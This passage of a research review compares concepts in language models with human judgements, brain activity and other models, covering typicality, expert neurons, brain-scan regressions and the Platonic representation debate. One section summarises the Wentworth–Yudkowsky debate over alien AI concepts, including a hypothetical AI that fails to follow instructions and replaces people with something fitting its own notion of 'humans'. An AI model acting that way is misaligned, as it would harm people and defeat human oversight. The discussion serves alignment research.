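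The same paper describes a case in which a model performs well but neither search would find a general concept. Llama 3.1 70B could name the previous or next item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week, with 98 percent accuracy, and could find the word or letter before or after a marker in an arbitrary sequence with 62 percent accuracy. Yet no head scored above 0.16 for representing "previous" and "next" consistently across these tasks, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for relations between words. The model may represent these concepts in a way that cosine similarity can't detect. But it also did badly on puzzles that ask for the next letter in an altered alphabet, as one would expect if it had learned particular lists rather than a general idea of "next". Its accuracy was 35 percent with the normal alphabet, 10 percent with two letters out of place and zero with ten.

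## Comparing model concepts with human judgements and brain activity

A model might represent "opposites" in the same way in every format and still have a different concept from the human one. To find out, some researchers compare models with the results of psychological experiments in which people sorted, rated or described things, and others compare them with recordings of brain activity. Few of these studies look at attention heads. Most use something coarser, such as the model's answers, its neurons or the vectors in its residual stream, which the studies usually call embeddings. The same model can look more or less human depending on which of these a study uses.

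### Categories and their typical members

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people consider some members of a category better examples of it than others. A robin, for instance, seems more of a bird than a penguin does. An item's typicality is how good an example of its category people judge it to be. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised typicality ratings from two of Rosch's studies and a later one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared the ratings with the embeddings of more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. All were open models, because companies don't give outsiders access to the embeddings of closed ones such as GPT-5 and Claude.

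For each item, the researchers took its row of the embedding matrix E, which no layer has changed yet, and its residual stream after every layer when the item appeared in a fixed prompt. An algorithm called k-means then sorted the items into as many groups as there are human categories, putting items with nearby vectors together. To compare these groups with the human categories, the researchers used adjusted mutual information (AMI):

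AMI = (MI − MI expected by chance) / (highest possible MI − MI expected by chance)

MI, or mutual information, is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about its human category. AMI is 1 if the two groupings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose there are four birds and four pieces of furniture, and the algorithm sorts them correctly except that one robin and one chair have changed places. MI is then 0.189 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect match. Random groups of this size have an MI of 0.115 on average, so

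AMI = (0.189 − 0.115) / (1 − 0.115) = 0.08

even though six of the eight items are in the right group. AMI is therefore much stricter than a percentage of correct answers.

The models had an average AMI of about 0.45 with the rows of E and about 0.55 at their best layer. This agreement is substantial, but it doesn't require a large language model. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Even word2vec and GloVe, two similar older methods, came close to the language models' best scores. Both learn only from which words occur near each other, so that information seems to be enough to separate categories such as birds and furniture.

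The models matched human judgements of typicality only weakly. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated the results with the human ratings. For most models, the correlation was below 0.2. With the rows of E, BERT reached 0.38, while most models that generate text stayed below 0.15. The correlations were even lower in the layers that separated the categories best.

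These low figures could mean that the models don't represent typicality, or that the angle between two word vectors is a poor way to measure it. There are good reasons to doubt the measure. The vector for "bird" also helps the model predict what comes after the word, such as "feeder" or "flu", and this changes its angle to "robin" for reasons unrelated to typicality. An average of the vectors for all the birds might represent the category better than the vector for its name. Raw vectors can also hide relations that a model represents, as the results with the concept lens suggest. Finally, the human raters were asked how good an example each item was, so the closest equivalent would be to ask the model the same question.

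### Compression against meaning

Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that language models compress their concepts more aggressively than people and lose meaning as a result. Their measure of this trade-off is

L = complexity + β × distortion

where complexity = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n. Here N is the number of items, n is the number in each group, and the sum runs over the groups. Complexity is the number of bits that a group reveals about which item it contains. For eight items, it is 0 bits if they are all in one group, 1 bit if they form two groups of four, and 3 bits if each is on its own. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the average vector of its group. Large groups have low complexity but high distortion, and small groups have the opposite. With β set to 1, the groups found in the models had a lower L than the human categories, whatever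 the number of groups. The researchers infer that people put up with "inefficient" categories because these preserve distinctions that are useful for flexible reasoning.

I would expect this result even if people and models had very similar concepts.

K-means forms clusters by minimising distortion. The human data contain no vectors, so the formula has to measure the spread of the human categories in the model's own space. Clusters chosen to be compact in that space will nearly always look more efficient there than categories that people chose for other reasons. In a space built from people's judgements, the human categories might well be more compact. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between L and models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so a low L doesn't seem to make a model better or worse at answering knowledge questions.

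### Choosing the odd one out

Psychologists have built a space from human judgements by showing people three objects at a time and asking which is the odd one out. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same task to two models that are now several generations old. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 descriptions of the objects and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 pictures. They collected about 4.7 million choices from each model, covering 1,854 objects, to compare with 4.7 million human choices. They used only the models' answers and did not examine their internals.

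They then fitted 66 non-negative numbers to each object so that similar objects would have high values in the same places. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and the object left out of the most similar pair is the predicted odd one out. Suppose there were only two numbers, for "animal" and "food", and a dog were (3, 0), a salmon (2, 1) and a loaf of bread (0, 3). The dog and the salmon would have a similarity of 6, the salmon and the bread 3, and the dog and the bread 0, so the bread would be the odd one out.

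Du and colleagues fitted the numbers separately for people and for each model:

| | People | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting new choices (chance is 33%) | 64.1% | 56.7% | 63.4% |
| Best possible accuracy, given inconsistent choices | 67.2% | 65.1% | 73.8% |
| Accuracy in sorting objects into 18 categories (chance is about 10%) | 87.1% | 83.4% | 78.3% |

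Many of the 66 dimensions were easy to label. People and models both had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. The main difference was that people relied more on how things look, even compared with the model that saw pictures. Only people had dimensions for white, red and black, and for shapes such as tubes and spheres. The models had separate dimensions for vegetables, headwear, livestock and frozen treats, which people lacked. Du and colleagues point out that people can recognise vegetables but may treat them as part of a broader food dimension.

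The same research helps to settle whether embeddings are a fair test. For 48 objects, Du and colleagues compared similarities derived from open models' odd-one-out choices with the cosine similarities of the models' internal vectors. In Qwen2-VL, which processes images as well as text, the choices correlated with human similarities at 0.70 and the vectors at only 0.42. In Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.49. The two measures correlated only moderately with each other, at 0.38 in Qwen2-VL and 0.55 in Llama 3.1. Embeddings can therefore make a model look much less human than its choices do, but the small difference in Llama 3.1 suggests that asking text models directly wouldn't necessarily remove the typicality gap.

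### Neurons that detect a concept

A study by Apple researchers found a much larger difference between embeddings and neurons. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked for "expert neurons" in three Pythia models. For a concept such as "cat", they had another language model write sentences about cats. They then checked how well each neuron's activity, taken alone, could separate 400 of these sentences from 1,000 sentences about other concepts. Neurons above a threshold counted as experts on cats. The similarity of two concepts was the overlap between their experts:

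overlap = (neurons expert on both) / (neurons expert on at least one)

If "cat" had 100 experts and "dog" had 80, with 60 in common, the overlap would be 60/120, or 0.5.

Fedzechkina and colleagues compared the overlaps with people's similarity ratings for 1,000 pairs of words. The correlation was 0.79 in the model with 12 billion parameters, 0.77 in the one with 1 billion and 0.70 in the one with 70 million. Agreement between people was 0.84. The correlation between the ratings and the cosine similarity of the two words' final-layer vectors never exceeded 0.25.

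They also looked for hierarchies. Of the neurons that were experts on all four of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42 percent were also experts on "animal". Across ten such groups, the share ranged from 32 percent for occupations to 76 percent for sports, while the baselines never exceeded 15 percent.

The comparison with word vectors is uneven because the neuron results drew on 400 sentences for each concept, while the vectors used one word without context. The overlaps could also have a simpler explanation. Texts about cats and dogs share words such as "pet" and "fur", so a neuron that detects fur could count as an expert on both. A neuron that responds to the word "animal" could count as an expert on all four animals and on "animal" itself, if the word occurs often enough in the sentences. The results are therefore good evidence that these models group topics much as people do, but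 weaker evidence that they treat a dog as a kind of animal. To test the latter, researchers could suppress the shared neurons and see whether the model still applies facts about animals to dogs.

Model size made little difference above one billion parameters. By contrast, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) reported that bigger models organise concepts more like WikiData, a public database of facts. But WikiData records what people have agreed on and written down, which may differ from how similar two things seem to them.

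### Abstract words

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, May 2026) reported that models' associations with abstract words, such as "justice" and "theory", differ widely from people's. The researchers repeated two experiments in which people had listed properties or situations that a word brought to mind. For "art", someone might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers gave the original instructions to 21 models, including some of the strongest available at the time, and used only the models' answers.

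In the first experiment, each answer went into one of four categories: sensations and movements, inner states and emotions, social content, or verbal associations. For each category, the researchers worked out its share of the answers to each of 293 words, then correlated the models' shares with the human ones. The results for three of the models were as follows:

| | Average | Sensations and movements | Inner states | Social content | Verbal associations |
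|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of people (estimate) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

No model had an average above 0.38. The models gave too many verbal associations and too few inner states, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the best model result was 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people.

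A language model sorted the answers into categories, but this can't explain the gap, because the correlations hardly changed when two of the researchers sorted a sample by hand. The human figure of 0.97 is a very high standard because it comes from comparing the averages of two groups, and averaging removes individual quirks. One person's answers would probably fall well short of it too. But averaging wouldn't explain why 21 models all differ from people in the same direction.

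The gap was much smaller when the researchers asked for ratings. The models rated how strongly each of 751 nouns relates to 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with about 0.87 between people, and larger models did better. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78 percent of the human level when rating but only 32 percent when listing properties.

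Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models represent these dimensions but don't use them as people do when they answer freely. They also found sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma 3 models that tracked many of the dimensions, and steering these features made the models produce more properties of the matching kind. Part of the gap may come from the training that turns a model into an assistant, since models without it were moderately closer to people.

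A model could also give these ratings because it has learned from text that people associate "funeral" with sadness, without sadness playing any part in how it uses the word elsewhere. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes the same difficulty, in which a reporter works out what a human would believe. Good ratings show that a model knows about human concepts, while free answers give some indication of which associations it uses without being asked.

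Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, compared ratings of words with brain activity. Twenty people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions. The words came from stories that one person told while the researchers recorded the magnetic fields produced by the speaker's brain activity, using magnetoencephalography (MEG). They then recorded the brain activity of 22 people listening to the stories. When people follow a story, some of their brain activity comes to resemble the speaker's. Both the human and model ratings helped predict this resemblance, even after the researchers accounted for the sounds of speech.

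Larger models came closer to the human results. The models differed most from people on animacy (how far a word relates to living things), emotion and social content. This partly fits the models' free answers, which mentioned few inner states. But in the rating task by Chlapanis and colleagues, the Gemma models did worst on the senses, so researchers don't yet agree on where models' ratings differ most from people's. Hong and colleagues used the models only as a source of ratings, so they did not compare the models' internal workings with brain activity.

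### Attention heads and brain scans

Other researchers do use what is inside the model. Du and colleagues found that the dimensions behind their models' choices matched activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that internal vectors from models that were inferring concepts from context predicted human judgements and also aligned with brain activity. The main study of individual heads is older. Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, compared the 144 heads of BERT with brain scans of people listening to stories:

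1. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of 63 people. The scanner had measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity, every 1.5 seconds. The researchers divided the surface of the brain into 1,000 small areas.
2. They gave BERT the words spoken during each scan, together with those from the previous 20 scans, or 30 seconds.
3. They recorded the output of every head, a list of 64 numbers, and averaged it over the words in the scan.
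4. Using two thirds of each story, they fitted a regression that predicted the activity of each brain area from the heads' outputs.
5. They tested the predictions on the remaining third and compared their accuracy with how well one listener's brain activity predicts another's.

Together, the heads predicted activity in language areas about as well as BERT's residual stream did, and mostly better than labels for parts of speech and grammatical relations. Language areas differed in how heavily their predictions relied on each head, and two patterns accounted for 92 percent of these differences. One of the patterns had a correlation of 0.65 with how far back in the text a head attends. Predictions for areas at the front of the brain and in the left anterior temporal lobe relied more on heads that attend far back, which fits earlier evidence that these areas combine information over longer stretches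 of a story.

This result depended on the division into heads. When Kumar and colleagues shuffled the regression weights between the heads in each layer, the two main patterns accounted for only 17 percent of the differences, and the highest correlation with distance fell to 0.26. GPT-2 also showed a strong correlation with distance, at 0.77.

They also tested how much each head's output reveals about grammatical relations, such as which noun is the object of a verb. For some brain areas, including the angular gyrus, heads that revealed more about grammar predicted activity better. This correlation disappeared in a version of BERT with random weights. It was weak for Broca's area, which researchers have long linked to grammar, and nearly absent for two areas in the middle of the prefrontal cortex.

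The study gives fairly good evidence that trained heads and brain areas divide up language in partly similar ways, but this evidence has little to do with concepts. How far back a head attends doesn't show what it copies, and Kumar and colleagues didn't look for a head and a brain area that both deal with animals or emotions. They found no one-to-one match between heads, grammatical relations and brain areas, and they don't present the heads as a model of how the brain works.

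### Why predicting brain activity does not show shared concepts

A regression can predict brain activity from the wrong concept. Suppose a brain area responds to words for food, and a model has a feature for kitchens but none for food. In a story where everyone eats in the kitchen, the regression gives the kitchen feature a large weight and predicts the area's activity well. The error would show only in a story where people eat somewhere else, such as at a picnic. Real regressions combine hundreds or thousands of numbers, so they can find many such substitutes. A successful prediction shows that something in the model varies with the brain's activity, but not that the two use the same concept, or that the model uses the information at all.

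*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such predictions depend on what a transformer computes. The researchers used scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, and tried to predict activity in 416 brain areas. A multilingual version of BERT made significant predictions in all three languages, in many of the same areas. But FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, did at least as well. FastText has no attention heads, so most of what these regressions used can't have come from attention.

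Context did help somewhat in explaining brain activity. When Yang and colleagues compared BERT's last layer with its input vectors, the last layer explained additional activity in 46 brain areas, while the input vectors added nothing in any area. All the effects were small. The highest average correlation for any large brain network was 0.038, which corresponds to about 0.14 percent of the variation in activity, although fMRI is so noisy that even a perfect model would have a low score.

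Yang and colleagues also dispute the idea that a model's layers follow the brain's hierarchy, with early layers matching areas for sound and later ones matching areas for meaning. They found that most layers predicted most areas about equally well, and that the best layer for an area differed from one language to another. They name Kumar and colleagues among those who had reported a hierarchy, but the two studies conflict less than this suggests. Kumar and colleagues saw an orderly progression in the outputs of the heads but not in the residual stream, which is all that Yang and colleagues tested. Yang and colleagues also gave BERT one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, which is too short for heads that look far back to reach distant words. Whether heads follow the brain's hierarchy is therefore still open.

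Interventions on the model could in principle provide stronger evidence. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared six multilingual models with brain scans of 112 people listening to the same book. They identified the parameters that matter for all three languages studied and set the most important 1 percent of them to zero. This reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60 percent. They interpret the drop as evidence that a small core of parameters shared across languages supports the match with the brain.

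However, the lesion did far more than remove a shared core. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, it raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, and guessing at random from Qwen's whole vocabulary would give about 150,000. The damaged model was much worse than random guessing, so it isn't surprising that it predicted brain activity less well. More surprisingly, about 40 percent of the correlation survived on average, which fits the view of Yang and colleagues that much of the prediction depends on simple information about words.

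The lesions to parameters that matter for a single language are more informative, because the models still worked afterwards. These lesions mainly weakened predictions for native speakers of that language. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the shared attention parameters were concentrated in some of the heads, so researchers could remove only those heads and see how the predictions change.

### Hierarchy, stability and composition

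In the position paper *From Found to Designed* (July 2026), Shani argues that the features researchers recover from language models fall far short of human concepts. Human concepts form hierarchies, combine systematically into new ones, and stay stable across occasions and people. A model's features come from statistical associations, and nothing in a transformer's design requires them to have any of these properties. Shani therefore proposes building concepts into models, for example by training a model to predict a meaning that several wordings share instead of one particular token. The paper contains no new experiments.

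Models reliably learn induction heads even though nothing in a transformer requires them, so the fact that a design doesn't require a structure is a weak reason to think a model lacks it. The evidence from human comparisons leans against Shani on hierarchy. Expert neurons for particular animals overlap with those for "animal", and ChatGPT-3.5's choices contain most of the category structure found in human choices. Shared vocabulary may explain part of the overlap, but Shani's argument needs evidence that hierarchy is missing. The low typicality scores don't show this because they concern differences between members of the same category.

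Shani points out that when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different random starting point, only some of the same features return. This instability may come from the autoencoder rather than the language model, which hasn't changed. Shani also notes that the features that return tend to be the ones that matter most to the model's behaviour. Human concepts aren't perfectly stable either. McCloskey and Glucksberg, whose ratings Shani and colleagues digitised, found that membership of everyday categories is a matter of degree.

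The argument is strongest on composition. Shani cites evidence that transformers often rely on memorised patterns and do worse when a problem requires combining more steps. That evidence is from 2023 and concerns much weaker models than today's, but results from inside models are also mixed. When Todd and colleagues combined function vectors, the combinations worked for one task and nearly always failed for another. The comparisons with human judgements do not help here, because they deal almost entirely with single words.

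Combined concepts would be a harder test than single words. A goldfish is a very typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, so its typicality as a pet fish can't be the average of the other two. Psychologists have long used such examples to show that human concepts don't combine by simple rules. If a model's typicality judgements changed as people's do when words are combined, and researchers could trace the change to particular heads or neurons, that would be better evidence of human-like concepts than any of the single-word correlations.

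## Whether different models arrive at the same concepts

If the world determines which concepts are worth having, separately trained models should learn many of the same ones, and an antonym head in one model would be a good guide to what researchers will find in others. If concepts depend more on the training data or on chance differences in training, researchers will need to study each model separately.

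### The natural abstraction hypothesis

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims. "Abstractability" means that for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information about the system that is relevant far away from it. "Human-compatibility" means that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. "Convergence" means that a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries.

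Most of Wentworth's examples support abstractability. When balls bounce around a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about where they started grows until the only information useful for prediction is what stays constant: the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on the gear's angle. Billions of things could in principle affect a sled's speed, yet controlling about a dozen is enough to make it consistent. A brain or neural network with limited computing power has good reason to find such summaries.

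The argument is weaker for everyday concepts. These examples come from physics and engineering, where people have spent centuries looking for variables that predict well, and "aunt" is not such a variable. The best summary also depends on what someone wants to predict. A sled's colour doesn't affect its speed but does matter to a shop that sells sleds. Wentworth presents the hypothesis as an open empirical question and proposes training models in simulated worlds with known abstractions to see which ones they learn.

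### Yudkowsky's case for alien concepts

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI to this hypothesis, which Yudkowsky seems to reject. Wentworth quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky calls an AI's thinking "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and says that the contents of a model like GPT-3 would probably not translate into human thought even if people could see past the numbers.

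Wentworth considers an extreme case in which the translation of a human concept into the AI's terms is too long to fit in the system. The AI could not follow instructions faithfully, because it could not represent what the words mean. An AI that cared about "humans" would care about its own version of the category, and might replace people with something else that fitted it and needed fewer resources. Interpretability tools would find only rough correlations that fail in new situations, however good the tools became. Wentworth says that Yudkowsky expects a long translation rather than none, and gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

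The claim in Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is more limited than the one in the quoted passage. Yudkowsky would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons in an AI, but expects larger differences in concepts that have more to do with actions, and the largest in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, an AI that has nothing like effort might have no concept of "easy to understand", and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) heavily reflective.

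Another commenter answered that an AI has to represent people's values to predict their behavior, however it works internally. This seems right for an AI that deals with people, although representing someone's values doesn't mean sharing them.

The reply also makes the disagreement harder to test, because experiments on convergence mostly use objects like dogs, cars and electrons, and Wentworth and Yudkowsky could both expect an AI to have concepts of these.

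### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from comparing models of text with models of images. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside, with images and texts as the shadows.

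As in representational similarity analysis, researchers compare which items each model treats as alike. Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item, they listed the k nearest neighbours in each model and calculated

score = average over all items of (neighbours on both lists) / k

Suppose k is 3 and the item is a dog. If the vision model's nearest pictures show a wolf, a cat and a fox, and the language model's nearest captions are about a cat, a wolf and a kennel, the score for this item is 2/3.

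With 1,024 pictures and k set to 10, better language models agreed more with the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether a score of 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

They suggest three causes of convergence: fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and neural networks favour simple solutions. They also show mathematically how it could happen in an idealised world. A model that learns which things occur together can arrange its vectors so that the similarity of a and b, measured by their dot product, is

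similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

If sleds and snow each appear in 1 percent of scenes and appear together in 0.5 percent, they appear together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 3.9. If every scene corresponds to exactly one picture and one caption, the ratio is the same in pictures and captions, so a vision model and a language model reach the same similarities.

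Real pictures and captions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture could easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their argument also concerns the scenes people choose to record, which are not a fair sample of the world. For example, most sleds are in a shed for most of the year, but photographs and stories usually show them in snow.

### Whether the agreement survives better measurement

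Some of the growth in similarity comes from how researchers measure it. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities among the items at once. It equals 1 if two models arrange the items identically, apart from rotation and overall scale. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA rises with the number of dimensions even for unrelated vectors. Studies also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Larger models can therefore seem more alike by chance.

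To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items many times so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the score each time. They took as their threshold, τ, a score that only about 5 percent of the shuffles exceeded. The corrected score is

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the original score is below τ. A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

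Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the evidence from neighbours. In a set of 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour for a car because there is no better choice. Among millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make in any pose. For one pair of models, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large sets. Agreement between pictures and text was stable only when the number of neighbours compared grew with the set, to 1 percent of the items. Recent language models that do better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more with vision models.

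Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision models and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. One of their results fits this less well, because the two kinds of model differed about as much in how they arranged whole categories as in how they arranged the members. Within categories, agreement between pictures and long captions was 77 to 85 percent of the agreement between vision models. When the researchers reduced each category to its average, the figure was at most 84 percent (0.79 compared with 0.94 or more).

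Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strength. Stretching the large distances in a model more than the small ones leaves every item's neighbours unchanged but can lower CKA, so two models can pass the neighbour test and fail the CKA test. They also found that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend because it applies to the best match among many layers. With fixed layers, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model, so models may be converging on the overall arrangement after all.

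Shi and colleagues attribute the drop with 15 million items at least partly to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours lie closer in a larger set. This is compatible with the point Koepke and colleagues wanted to make, since models that share a representation should agree at every scale.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes that relations between items converge even though distances don't. Part of its evidence came from minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items by the shortest possible set of links. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the earlier evidence.

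Vision and language models agree on broad categories well above chance, but that is much less than a shared ontology. These comparisons also measure only which items a model groups together, not whether two models draw the same inferences.

### Which heads recur

Some kinds of attention head appear in nearly every language model researchers examine. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction as a universal attention pattern and notes that many transformers form heads that attend to the previous token. *Successor Heads* (2023) reports heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Feucht and colleagues found concept induction heads in four open models, and MAPS found heads for capitals in Pythia and Llama.

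These studies looked for a known kind of head, and a model with hundreds of heads offers many chances to find one. It is harder to take every head in one model and find its counterpart in another. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this with 26 small designs, which they trained repeatedly from different random starting points. They trained most designs 50 times and the largest, with 124 million parameters, 5 times. For each head, they proceeded as follows:

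1. They recorded its attention weights on 100 prompts.
2. They calculated the cosine similarity between these weights and those of every head in the same layer of another copy of the model.
3. They kept the best match and averaged the results over all the other copies.

In one eight-layer model, the average stability of heads was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and also the least like other heads in their own layer. Heads were less stable on longer prompts. A common training change that keeps weights small made heads more stable in the deeper models.

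Even 0.70 may overstate the agreement. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so all heads have the same attention pattern at that position. Many heads also put most of their attention on the first token from later positions. If two heads each put 0.9 of their attention on the first token and the other 0.1 on a different word, their cosine similarity is 0.81/0.82, or 0.99, even though they share only the first token. The measure also does not cover what the heads output. It can still show which layers vary most, and the middle layers matter here because concept induction heads are mostly in the early-middle layers.

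Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads. They used CKA for the stream and cosine similarity for the heads, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But it would make sense for models to hold similar information while dividing the work among heads differently. If so, a claim about what a model represents might apply to other models even if a claim about one of its heads does not.

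The heads that recur most reliably across models follow general procedures. Attending to the previous token or repeating what followed an earlier match requires no particular concept and helps with almost any text. Successor heads and heads for capitals are better evidence of shared concepts, although people have often written down the order of the weekdays and the names of capitals. There is less evidence about unusual heads, such as the rhyme head and the same-set suppression head, which Luger and colleagues described in only one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

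### Shared text and shared design

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they could arrive at the same concepts without having discovered anything about the world. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all used parts of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) states that completely independent training data is unattainable for the largest models, and that separating the effect of shared data from that of a shared world remains an open problem. Comparing text with images helps, but photographs also reflect people's choices about what to show.

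Several results suggest that training data matters a great deal. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that concepts on related topics clustered reliably in three of four models, but synonyms did so in only one. Models that mainly learn which words occur together would show this pattern, since "doctor" and "hospital" often appear in the same passage, while a writer who uses "doctor" has less need for "physician".

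*Convergent Evolution* (2026) kept the design of a small transformer fixed and changed its training text. A repeating pattern in the vectors for numbers appeared every time, but some changes made it harder for a probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors, to read information about the numbers. Two models can therefore share a visible pattern and still differ in how easily a probe can read information from their vectors.

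Shared design can also make models look similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to their common architecture. Overlapping words may explain part of it. Within any model, even one with random weights, two sentences that share many words start with many of the same vectors, so untrained models will tend to match in which sentences they represent as similar. CKA also depends on the width of the models and the number of items, so the comparison needs a correction for chance. Still, if models with no knowledge can score 0.864, a high score is not evidence of shared knowledge.

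*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally to the inference that models have recovered the structure of reality because they agree. Agreement between models also doesn't show that their concepts resemble people's, since Wentworth's claims of convergence and human-compatibility are separate. For example, the 21 models that listed associations with abstract words all differed from people in the same direction.

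Language models learn from text written by people, which is a reason to expect their concepts to be fairly human whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. Training on this text may be enough to give today's models such concepts. The hypothesis matters more for systems that learn mainly from other sources, because only the world itself could make their concepts similar to ours.

### Models of proteins, molecules and galaxies

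A cleaner test would be to train models of different designs on separate data that no person wrote or selected, then compare the models' concepts with one another and with human concepts. A few studies meet some of these conditions.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), by Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, comes closest to addressing this question for attention heads. It studies two transformers trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids. The models treat each amino acid as a token. ESM-C learned only from these chains, while ESM-3 also had data about proteins' structure and function. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice. When the researchers hid one amino acid in an exact repeat, both models filled it in correctly at least 99 percent of the time. When mutations had made the two copies differ, accuracy was about 79 percent.

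The researchers found 149 heads in ESM-3 that were consistently important for these near-repeats. Of these, 99 attended to positions a fixed distance away, 43 favoured particular amino acids, and the remaining 7 were induction heads, which attended to the matching place in the other copy. ESM-C used a similar mechanism. Induction therefore doesn't depend on human language. But the protein models are also transformers, and repetition is common in both proteins and text, so the finding is better evidence of how transformers handle repeated sequences than of shared concepts.

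The amino-acid heads and some of the neurons are more relevant to concepts. Certain neurons responded to groups of amino acids that have similar chemical properties or that often replace one another in evolution. Biologists use such groups too, which is some evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The evolutionary groups are weaker evidence than the chemical ones, because biologists identified them by comparing related proteins, and the models learned from the same kind of sequences. Chemists can measure the chemical properties without looking at any protein sequence.

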